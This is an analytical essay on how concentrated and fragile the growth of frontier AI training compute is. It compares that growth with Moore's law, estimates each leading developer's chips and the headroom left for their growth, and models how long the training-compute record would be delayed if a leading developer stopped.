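Tuomi objects in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that there is much less regularity to explain than people think. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 family, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then rose very fast as Intel put more memory on the same chip. In 1965 Moore projected the complexity of the chips that were cheapest per component, but in 1975 he switched to the most complex chips available.

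Over the whole period, the two-year version of Moore's law is more accurate than this suggests. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years would give 52 million by 2000, and that year's Pentium 4 had 42 million. (The popular version's 18-month doubling would give about 1.5 billion.) The long-run rate was therefore close to Moore's, but the pace varied by more than a factor of two within that period.

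Intel's figures exaggerate the unevenness, since one firm's products jump with each new design, but prices across the industry were uneven too. The price index for memory chips that Tuomi cites fell by about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s and by about 19 percent a year from 1986 to 1996. Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. If Moore's law were an average over very many small, independent improvements, it should have been smoother.

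### From seven leading chipmakers to three

The number of firms that can make the most advanced chips has also fallen. Three American companies introduced the 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, and by 1977 seven firms were making it, five American and two Japanese. In 2022, according to the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, only three firms could make logic chips (the kind that carry out calculations) below 10 nanometers at commercial scale: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel. Two other large manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete at that level. China's SMIC had generally not produced such chips commercially, with the possible exception of one for mining cryptocurrency. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers memory chips and the second covers logic chips.

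Rising costs made it harder for companies to stay in the group. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, puts the inflation-adjusted cost of a new chip factory at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, an increase of about 17 percent a year. When Intel gave up memory chips in the mid-1980s, it had a leading design ready, but it would have had to spend about $400 million on new factories at a time when, as Moore recalled, nobody was making money from memory.

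Memory chips kept improving without Intel, and logic chips kept advancing after Intel lost its dominance in the mid-2010s. By 2022, TSMC was earning more than half of its revenue from its 7- and 5-nanometer production lines. In both cases, rivals close behind the leader carried on when it fell back. Only three firms are left, so a problem that stopped two of them would leave just one to continue.

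### A product and a budget

If a small, closely coordinated group of firms could sustain Moore's law, the small number of AI developers is not in itself a reason to expect training compute to grow less steadily. The two trends are also similar in that AI developers, like chipmakers, share suppliers, but the quantities that are growing are different.

Moore's law describes the density and cost of a product. Once engineers know how to make a denser chip, they can go on making it even if their research budget is cut. In the chip industry's slump of 1984 and 1985, demand was about a third of what customers had predicted, prices collapsed, and Intel closed about a dozen factories and cut a third of its staff, but chips didn't become less dense or slower as a result. Progress can stall, and Tuomi notes that the speed of Intel's processors stopped rising in 1982 for about three and a half years.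 When progress resumed, it started from the level already reached.

Training compute, by contrast, has grown mostly through larger budgets for single projects, which a company can cut. If the budget for the largest run halved next year while chips improved at the recent rate of 1.49 times a year, the run would use about 75% as much compute as the last one (0.5 × 1.49), rather than five times as much, as it would on trend.

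Training compute has some protection of the same kind. The record for the largest run cannot fall, and a developer can still use the chips it owns after a budget cut, so it can repeat a run of the same size fairly cheaply. The quarter of the growth that comes from cheaper computing is as permanent as other improvements in chips. But these protect only the level already reached, and growth of five times a year needs a much larger budget every year.

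Moore's law needed growing budgets too, but they grew far more slowly than those for AI training. The cost of a chip factory, growing 17 percent a year, doubles in a little over four years, while the cost of the largest training run, growing 3.4 times a year, doubles in about seven months. Chipmakers could also spread their costs over a mass market, whose buyers kept finding new uses for chips. Tuomi describes how calculators, later personal computers and then the internet each rescued the industry. An AI developer has to pay for a whole training run before it can sell access to the resulting model.

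Schaller discusses a comparison between Moore's law and American railways, whose track grew exponentially in the nineteenth century and then leveled off because lines to smaller towns weren't worth their cost. He rejects the comparison because laying track spreads an existing technology, while Moore's law is about the pace of new ideas. By that distinction, most of the growth in training compute resembles the growth of the railways, since it comes from using more chips and running them for longer. It will continue only while someone expects a larger run to be worth the money.

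## How many firms' decisions lie behind frontier compute

A training run the size of Grok 4's depends on four groups of firms. Developers, such as OpenAI, decide how large a model to train. Data-center owners decide how many chips to install and who may rent them. Chip designers, such as Nvidia, decide which chips to offer and how many to order from the factories. Processor and memory manufacturers decide how much factory capacity to build, which limits how many chips anyone can buy. Only the developers choose the size of a run, but any of the other groups can limit it.

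### From developers to factories

Computing capacity is usually compared in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a newer chip may count as two or more. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were running worldwide, so these five developers used about 38 percent.

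Most of the data centers belong to hyperscalers, companies that own very large ones. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. These figures count rented chips under the company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, hardly appear in them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

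Chip design is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total capacity, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. Its share of the whole market for making other companies' chips, including older kinds, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and specialized packaging that joins it to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

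In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of the memory and packaging those chips need, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic chips. TSMC could have made more AI processors by making fewer chips for other products, but there was almost no spare memory or packaging for them.

The effective number of firms, which is one divided by the Herfindahl index, makes the four groups comparable. For owners, designers and manufacturers, the published shares give only an upper limit on this number. For example, if Nvidia has a 60 percent share among designers, the index is at least 0.6² = 0.36 and the effective number is at most 2.8, however the other designers divide the rest.

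| Group | Largest shares | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% (of the five) | 4.5 |
| Data-center owners | Google about 25%, five hyperscalers 71% | at most 8.7 |
| Chip designers | Nvidia over 60% | at most 2.8 |
| Makers of advanced logic chips | TSMC about 90% | about 1.2 |

Adding these numbers up would exaggerate how many firms are involved, because several firms belong to more than one group. Google trains models, owns more AI computing capacity than any other company and designs its own chips. It also rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Thirteen companies, including the three memory makers, fill all the leading positions if smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave are left out. A training run also needs all four groups at once, just as a new generation of chips needs all its suppliers, so the groups' errors don't average out.

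### How Epoch AI estimated the developers' chips

No developer publishes a count of its chips, so the estimates come from indirect evidence of very uneven quality.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of electric power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
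| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its data centers |

In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-center power that OpenAI said it would have at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling roughly three months earlier. It then divided the power by what each kind of chip draws, including the chip's share of server and network power. This gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar total of 1.64 million.

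For Google DeepMind, the calculation runs from the parent company down:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million.

The 46 percent of Google's AI computing attributed to DeepMind's models is the weakest part of the estimate. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other. It similarly assumed that roughly half of Meta's working chips are used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users, and that the other half serve the AI lab. Epoch AI calls the Meta split "pretty rough".

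The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so its estimate may be biased, and reported spending suggests a lower number. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, while its capacity in the memo is about three quarters of OpenAI's. Both ratios could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips.

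SpaceXAI's number is the most certain because the company has stated how many chips it installed at its Colossus sites near Memphis. The documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 to account for the chance that the next cluster was already partly running.

All five figures cover research, training and inference together. They also depend on which chips are counted as a developer's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent.

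### Five firms or the whole world

Dividing each developer's capacity by the total for the five gives shares of 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent. The Herfindahl index is then

H = 0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22.

This gives an effective number of 4.5 firms. Gabaix's h, the group's volatility relative to a single firm's if all of them grow independently, is √0.22, or 0.47. That is about nine times his 0.053 for US firms. (The comparison is loose, because his ratios of sales to GDP don't add up to one.)

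The effective number of firms changes little across the wide ranges in the estimates. With OpenAI and DeepMind at the top of their ranges and the other three at the bottom, it falls to 3.6. The most equal split that the ranges allow gives 4.9. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for December 2024 give 4.6, so the number stayed about the same during 2025 even though the five firms' combined compute roughly quadrupled and Anthropic overtook Meta.

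The five firms' shares shrink to between 4 and 11 percent when measured against all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. If every other user is treated as too small to matter, H is 0.033 and h is 0.18, equivalent to about 31 equal firms. This is a lower limit for h, because some of the other users are certainly not tiny. If ten equal users accounted for everything outside the five, h would be 0.27. The total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI gets 16 million by assuming that chips start running about three months after their sale. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, the five used just over half of them, and the lower limit for h rises to 0.24.

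Whether to measure a firm's share against the world's AI compute or the five frontier developers' combined compute depends on the question. If all of OpenAI's chips went idle, the five developers' total would fall by 28 percent and the world's by 11 percent. The world total is appropriate for measuring how steadily AI computing grows as an industry. For the growth of frontier developers, the relevant total is their own, because chips used to recommend videos, for example, contribute nothing to their models.

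Both calculations concern totals, but the largest training run is a single run, so it also matters how many developers could carry out a run of record size. All five had the hardware to match the largest known run, Grok 4's, which used 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the peak, and typically reaches about 40 percent of that, or about 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could have repeated the run in about 24 days with all its chips, or in about four months with a fifth of them.

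According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The lead has passed between sites belonging to Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon (for Anthropic), Microsoft and Meta, so this trend also reflects the decisions of a very small group of firms rather than any one of them.

### A wide field and a narrow frontier

This count is arguably too narrow. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but thinks it likely goes to smaller language-model developers, to companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download), and to AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. The owners are more varied too. According to Epoch AI, around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects supported by governments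 outside the United States. Companies rather than states seem to own most of these projects.

Many developers have also passed levels of compute that were once exceptional. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. The first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 notable models will exceed that level by the start of 2030.

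Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run each year by extending trends in spending, price-performance and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for the number near the top. From this it drew a sample of models for each year and counted those above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest cluster of chips levels off at $30 billion, has 61 such models by 2030, and the aggressive one, with a $1 trillion cluster, has 528.

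A fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier every year. In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4, it would reach about 5×10²⁹ FLOP by the start of 2030, 5,000 times as much as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The 324 models are equally weak evidence about the frontier of 2025, since 10²³ FLOP is also one five-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. When the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a developer using one five-thousandth of the frontier's compute is more than five years behind.

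The same projections include a more relevant number, the count of notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a model at that cutoff is about 17 months behind the leader. The median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, out of 162 notable models. The conservative scenario has 3, which is also the historical median, and assumes that just one or two developers keep investing at the highest level. One developer can train several models a year, so the 11 models might come from five or six developers.

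The aggressive scenario has 56. If that came true, the frontier would no longer be narrow, and the case for fragility would be much weaker. But a great many developers would have to increase their spending almost as fast as the leader, and most of those outside the five are far from able to. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

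Governments and universities have almost completely dropped out of the frontier. In 2019, the most powerful known AI supercomputer was the US Department of Energy's Summit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it began operating. Companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public sector's fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

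The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the distribution. But governments disclose their systems more often than companies do, so the dataset likely underrepresents company systems, and the true shift was probably larger.

With this shift, government laboratories stopped being decision-makers at the frontier. Their budgets come from legislatures and don't depend on customers paying for AI products. Researchers at public institutions can still rent computing from cloud companies, but the leading private systems grew 2.7 times a year and the leading public ones only 1.9 times, so public budgets no longer determine how fast the frontier grows. The remaining decision-makers all sell AI products or belong to companies that do.

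### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

The compute that the leading developers don't use matters mainly because they can take it over. A developer's compute can keep growing faster than the world's total only if its share increases, and no share can exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI calls the room left for that share to grow "headroom."

It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and both quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2025, while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year:

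share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ.

They hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and a little over 80 percent after five. In the sixth year they reach 100 percent. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total, which depends on how many chips the factories produce.

The leading developers could use up the remaining capacity sooner. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth in the world's total slowed to that rate while the two leaders kept quadrupling their capacity each year, they would be using all of it in about three and a half years. All five developers together, starting from 38 percent, would reach that point in only about two years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, projected that the world's total would grow even more slowly, by a factor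 of 2.25 a year to the end of 2027, and expected the leading developers to use an increasing share.

Fourfold growth for the leaders is also an assumption, but it is supported by their compute spending, which is growing three- to fourfold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Because each dollar buys more computing every year, capacity should grow faster than spending.

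The leaders already seem to be outbidding other users. By May 2026, AI chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Some of the capacity they take comes from their closest rivals. That month, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, with around 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal used up some of Anthropic's headroom but none of the five firms' combined headroom, because it moved chips from one of the five to another.

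Different decisions will set the pace once the headroom is gone. At present, a developer can grow faster than the industry by paying more than other customers. Later, fourfold annual growth would require the world's total compute to grow fourfold too. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips, and thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

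The manufacturers' decisions about new factories would then limit every developer at once. According to Epoch AI's figures, manufacturers increased the supply of the packaging that AI chips need from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, or about 2.2 times a year. Better chip designs get more computing out of each wafer, so total compute can grow faster than the packaging supply.

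The largest training run could keep growing for a while after the headroom runs out, because a developer can also move chips to it from research and inference. OpenAI spent roughly 7 percent of its 2024 computing budget on the final training runs of its released models. Raising that share to 35 percent would cover one year of fivefold growth, but a second year would require 175 percent.

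## What happens to the record when one firm stops or changes course

The record is the compute used in the single largest training run so far, so one developer can raise it alone by using much more compute than anyone else has. If that developer later stops, the record stays flat until another developer catches up and passes it.

### Two systems from one laboratory

The clearest case of one developer moving the frontier alone is DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. Most of the two systems' training compute went into simulating games for them to learn from. When Epoch AI includes them among the frontier models, its estimate of compute growth after 2018 drops from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,300-fold at the higher rate and about 390-fold at the lower one.

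The two systems are so large that they raise the frontier just before the start of 2018, where Epoch AI's fit has its break. Including them makes growth look faster before the break and slower after it. Over the whole period from 2010 to May 2024, the estimate is 5.3 times a year with or without them. So one laboratory could distort the estimated growth rate over several years, but it had almost no effect on the estimate for the full fourteen years.

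Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because they relied on intensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) when most large models didn't. That is reasonable for forecasting the size of language models, but less so for asking whether one firm's decision can move the frontier, because it removes the best example. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how developers train language models, so the two systems look less unusual now than they did in 2024.

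### Who has held the record

GPT-3 was the largest model at the start of the decade. Later record-setters include Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, October 2021), PaLM (Google, April 2022), GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) and Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind, December 2023). The largest known runs since then are xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025).

These models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3×10²³ FLOP and calculated how much training compute GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra would have used if the record had grown by a factor of 4 or 5 each year. The last row of the table extends the calculation to Grok 4.

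| Model | Growing 4× a year | Growing 5× a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁷ | 5×10²⁶ |

All three estimates fall between the two lines. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 4.3 times a year.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the rates of 4 and 5 times a year come from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. An estimate made in June 2020 would have been 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give a range of about 2×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. That range includes Gemini Ultra, but it also includes almost anything else Google might plausibly have trained.

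The line still helps show how much depended on each firm. Without GPT-4, the record on this list would have reached GPT-4's level nine months later, with Gemini Ultra. This assumes Google would have trained Gemini Ultra anyway, which is doubtful because it was competing with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Four makers or partnerships kept the record near the same line over five years, and none held the record throughout.

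### OpenAI trains a smaller model

OpenAI, a former record-holder for training compute, changed course in 2025 and stopped scaling up. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP or more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4.5 and about an eighth of Grok 4's total, though it classes its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

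The reason was that post-training suddenly became a better use of additional compute than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Until around September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper because post-training used so much less. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new techniques could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without them.

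OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models are slow and use many chips, and post-training on that scale also needed more data than OpenAI probably had. Chips were scarce too: Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, and would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Anthropic's models were also consistently better than OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI would have lost customers by waiting.

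The training compute record still rose, because xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. If xAI had never trained a large model, GPT-4.5 would probably have held the record at a slightly lower level, because Epoch AI thinks it cost somewhat less to train than Grok 4's $500 million. In this case, losing either developer would have made little difference to the record.

Other developers had found the same cheaper route, however, and most were also holding back on larger runs. xAI was the exception, but it gained little. Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result." The 2025 record therefore depended on a decision that most of the field thought was poor value, which makes it more fragile than a record that several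 developers are about to break.

### After Grok 4

If the compute record had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2025. You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. If the record reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2027, it will have grown by a factor of only about 1.6 a year since Grok 4.

Epoch AI expected the pause in scaling to end, and thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, so post-training would soon use as much compute as pretraining and no longer give large gains for relatively little compute. OpenAI was also installing many more chips.

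Whether it did is unknown. Epoch AI's table of models has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Fable 5, all of which came out after Grok 4. It lists an estimate of 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026. That is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, yet the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Each of these models used less than a twenty-fifth of what the fivefold trend implies for the largest run by July 2026. So most of that year's releases from one of the world's strongest developers seem to have contributed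 nothing to the record. This makes it somewhat more likely that growth has slowed since Grok 4, rather than continued out of public view, because one fewer developer could have trained something much larger in secret. It doesn't rule out a larger run at OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss reveals

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average, over all the word fragments in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50 percent it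 would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

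The slow part of the curve is consistent with a pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, which is more than a year older. He warns that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison.

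It is tempting to read the steep part as proof that OpenAI is training much larger models again. But loss depends on both the amount of compute and how efficiently the developer uses it. Roughly,

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods and data,

and the loss reveals something about the product only. If OpenAI's methods became three times as efficient between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.5 could have reached the same loss with a third of the compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, who welcomes the data, points to this gap when he asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis in place of dates.

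Anthropic's record suggests that the distinction matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responds to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Yet most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the curve includes three unreleased models that McCandlish's statement doesn't cover. The latest of them, from November, has a much lower loss and could have been much larger.

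The loss also leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese outlet oaoage, lists losses of about 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but a much higher score for o3 on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A developer could multiply its total training compute through reinforcement learning without changing the loss. So the trend in loss, whether steep or flat, doesn't prove whether training runs are growing.

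The most plausible account of OpenAI's curve combines a fix to its pretraining with a larger supply of chips. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the resulting model as two years of research arriving at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier runs had needed, so it could quickly train larger models. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

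If gw is right, a leading developer can miss about two years of scaling and then make up much of the missed growth, because its chips keep accumulating in the meantime. A forecaster would hope for such a quick recovery from a bad shock. But the size of the recovery in FLOP is unknown, so the loss data can't show whether OpenAI has returned to its earlier trend.

### How long it takes to replace the leader

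The cost of losing the leader can be put as a delay. Let r be the size of the leader's largest run divided by the size of the next developer's, and let g be the factor by which runs grow each year. If the leader disappears and the next developer carries on growing at the same rate, it reaches the leader's level after t years, where

gᵗ = r, so t = ln r / ln g.

From then on, the record follows its old path t years late. With growth of 5 times a year and a twofold lead, the delay t is ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. With a fivefold lead, the delay is exactly one year.

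The same formula applies when a developer jumps ahead of the trend. If it trains a model with five times the compute the trend would suggest, the others need about a year to catch up, and the record doesn't change until they do. The AlphaGo systems produced this pattern in Epoch AI's fit, with fast growth before the jump and slow growth after it.

Nobody publishes the current run sizes that the formula requires, so the table uses a rough substitute, Epoch AI's median estimates of each developer's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. It removes the developers one after another, starting with the largest, and also shows the delay if compute grew more slowly, at 2 times a year.

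| Developers lost | Next in line | Lead (r) | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 0.7 months | 1.7 months |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic | 1.46 | 2.8 months | 6.6 months |
| All but Meta and SpaceXAI | Meta | 1.75 | 4.2 months | 9.7 months |
| All but SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 2.83 | 7.8 months | 18 months |

Losing the developer with the most computing power would thus delay the record by less than a month, and losing four of the five would delay it by about 8 months. These delays are short because training runs grow fivefold a year, so even a developer with a third of the leader's capacity is only months behind. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same gaps would take more than twice as long to close.

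The estimates of capacity are uncertain, but this doesn't change the result much. If OpenAI's capacity is at the top of its estimated range and every other firm's is at the bottom, losing OpenAI would delay the record by about 6 months. If Google DeepMind has more computing power than OpenAI, which Epoch AI's ranges allow, losing OpenAI would not delay the record at all.

More seriously, capacity is a poor guide to who trains the largest models. SpaceXAI had the least capacity of the five but the largest known run. OpenAI had the most capacity and had just trained a model with about an eighth as much compute. The formula gives very different answers when applied to known runs instead of capacity. If GPT-5 had been the next-largest model after Grok 4, losing xAI would have set the record back by about 15 months (ln 7.6 / ln 5 = 1.26 years). Counting GPT-4.5 as well probably makes the delay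 much shorter.

Capacity measures how soon the others *could* replace the leader. It may overstate the delay, since a developer that falls behind can put a larger share of its chips into one run. If SpaceXAI were the only one left, it could make up for a 2.8-fold gap by raising that share from, say, 7 percent to 20 percent. But the experience of 2025 suggests that a developer with enough chips may well decide against a larger run.

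The formula also assumes that the next developer's runs grow as fast as the leader's, as they did in the past. Epoch AI found that, up to May 2024, the training compute of the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grew about fivefold a year, and Meta's about sevenfold, though with wide margins of error. Developers' models also stay close in capability. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

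### Whether the others would carry on

When a developer leaves, its chips usually don't. SpaceXAI's lease of the Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic in May 2026 is the best example so far. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on computing in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone corresponds to almost half of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025. It would have raised Anthropic's by about 24 percent, equal to some six or seven weeks of growth at 5 times a year. The company with the largest known training run had become a landlord to a rival. (SpaceXAI hasn't given up on large data centers. It was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.)

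Transfers like this shorten the delay and can reverse it. Suppose OpenAI closed and the other four developers took over its chips in proportion to their own capacity. Each one's capacity would grow by 40 percent, and Google DeepMind would end up with about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, 27 percent more than OpenAI had. By the measure in the table, the record would run almost two months ahead of its old path. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI would certainly look for new customers.

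In practice the gain would be smaller. The chips would be spread across many sites, and training a model across several data centers is less efficient than training it in one. Other developers would also need the money to rent the chips, so this works only if the problem is specific to OpenAI and the others are still financially sound.

Alternatively, the remaining developers might slow down. If they spend so much mainly because they fear falling behind each other, a weaker race would give each of them less reason to increase its budget. The effect on the largest run is less clear, because competition also pushes developers to release models quickly. OpenAI might have trained a much larger GPT-5 if it could have waited another year. With fewer rivals, a developer could take the time for longer and larger runs but would have less need of them.

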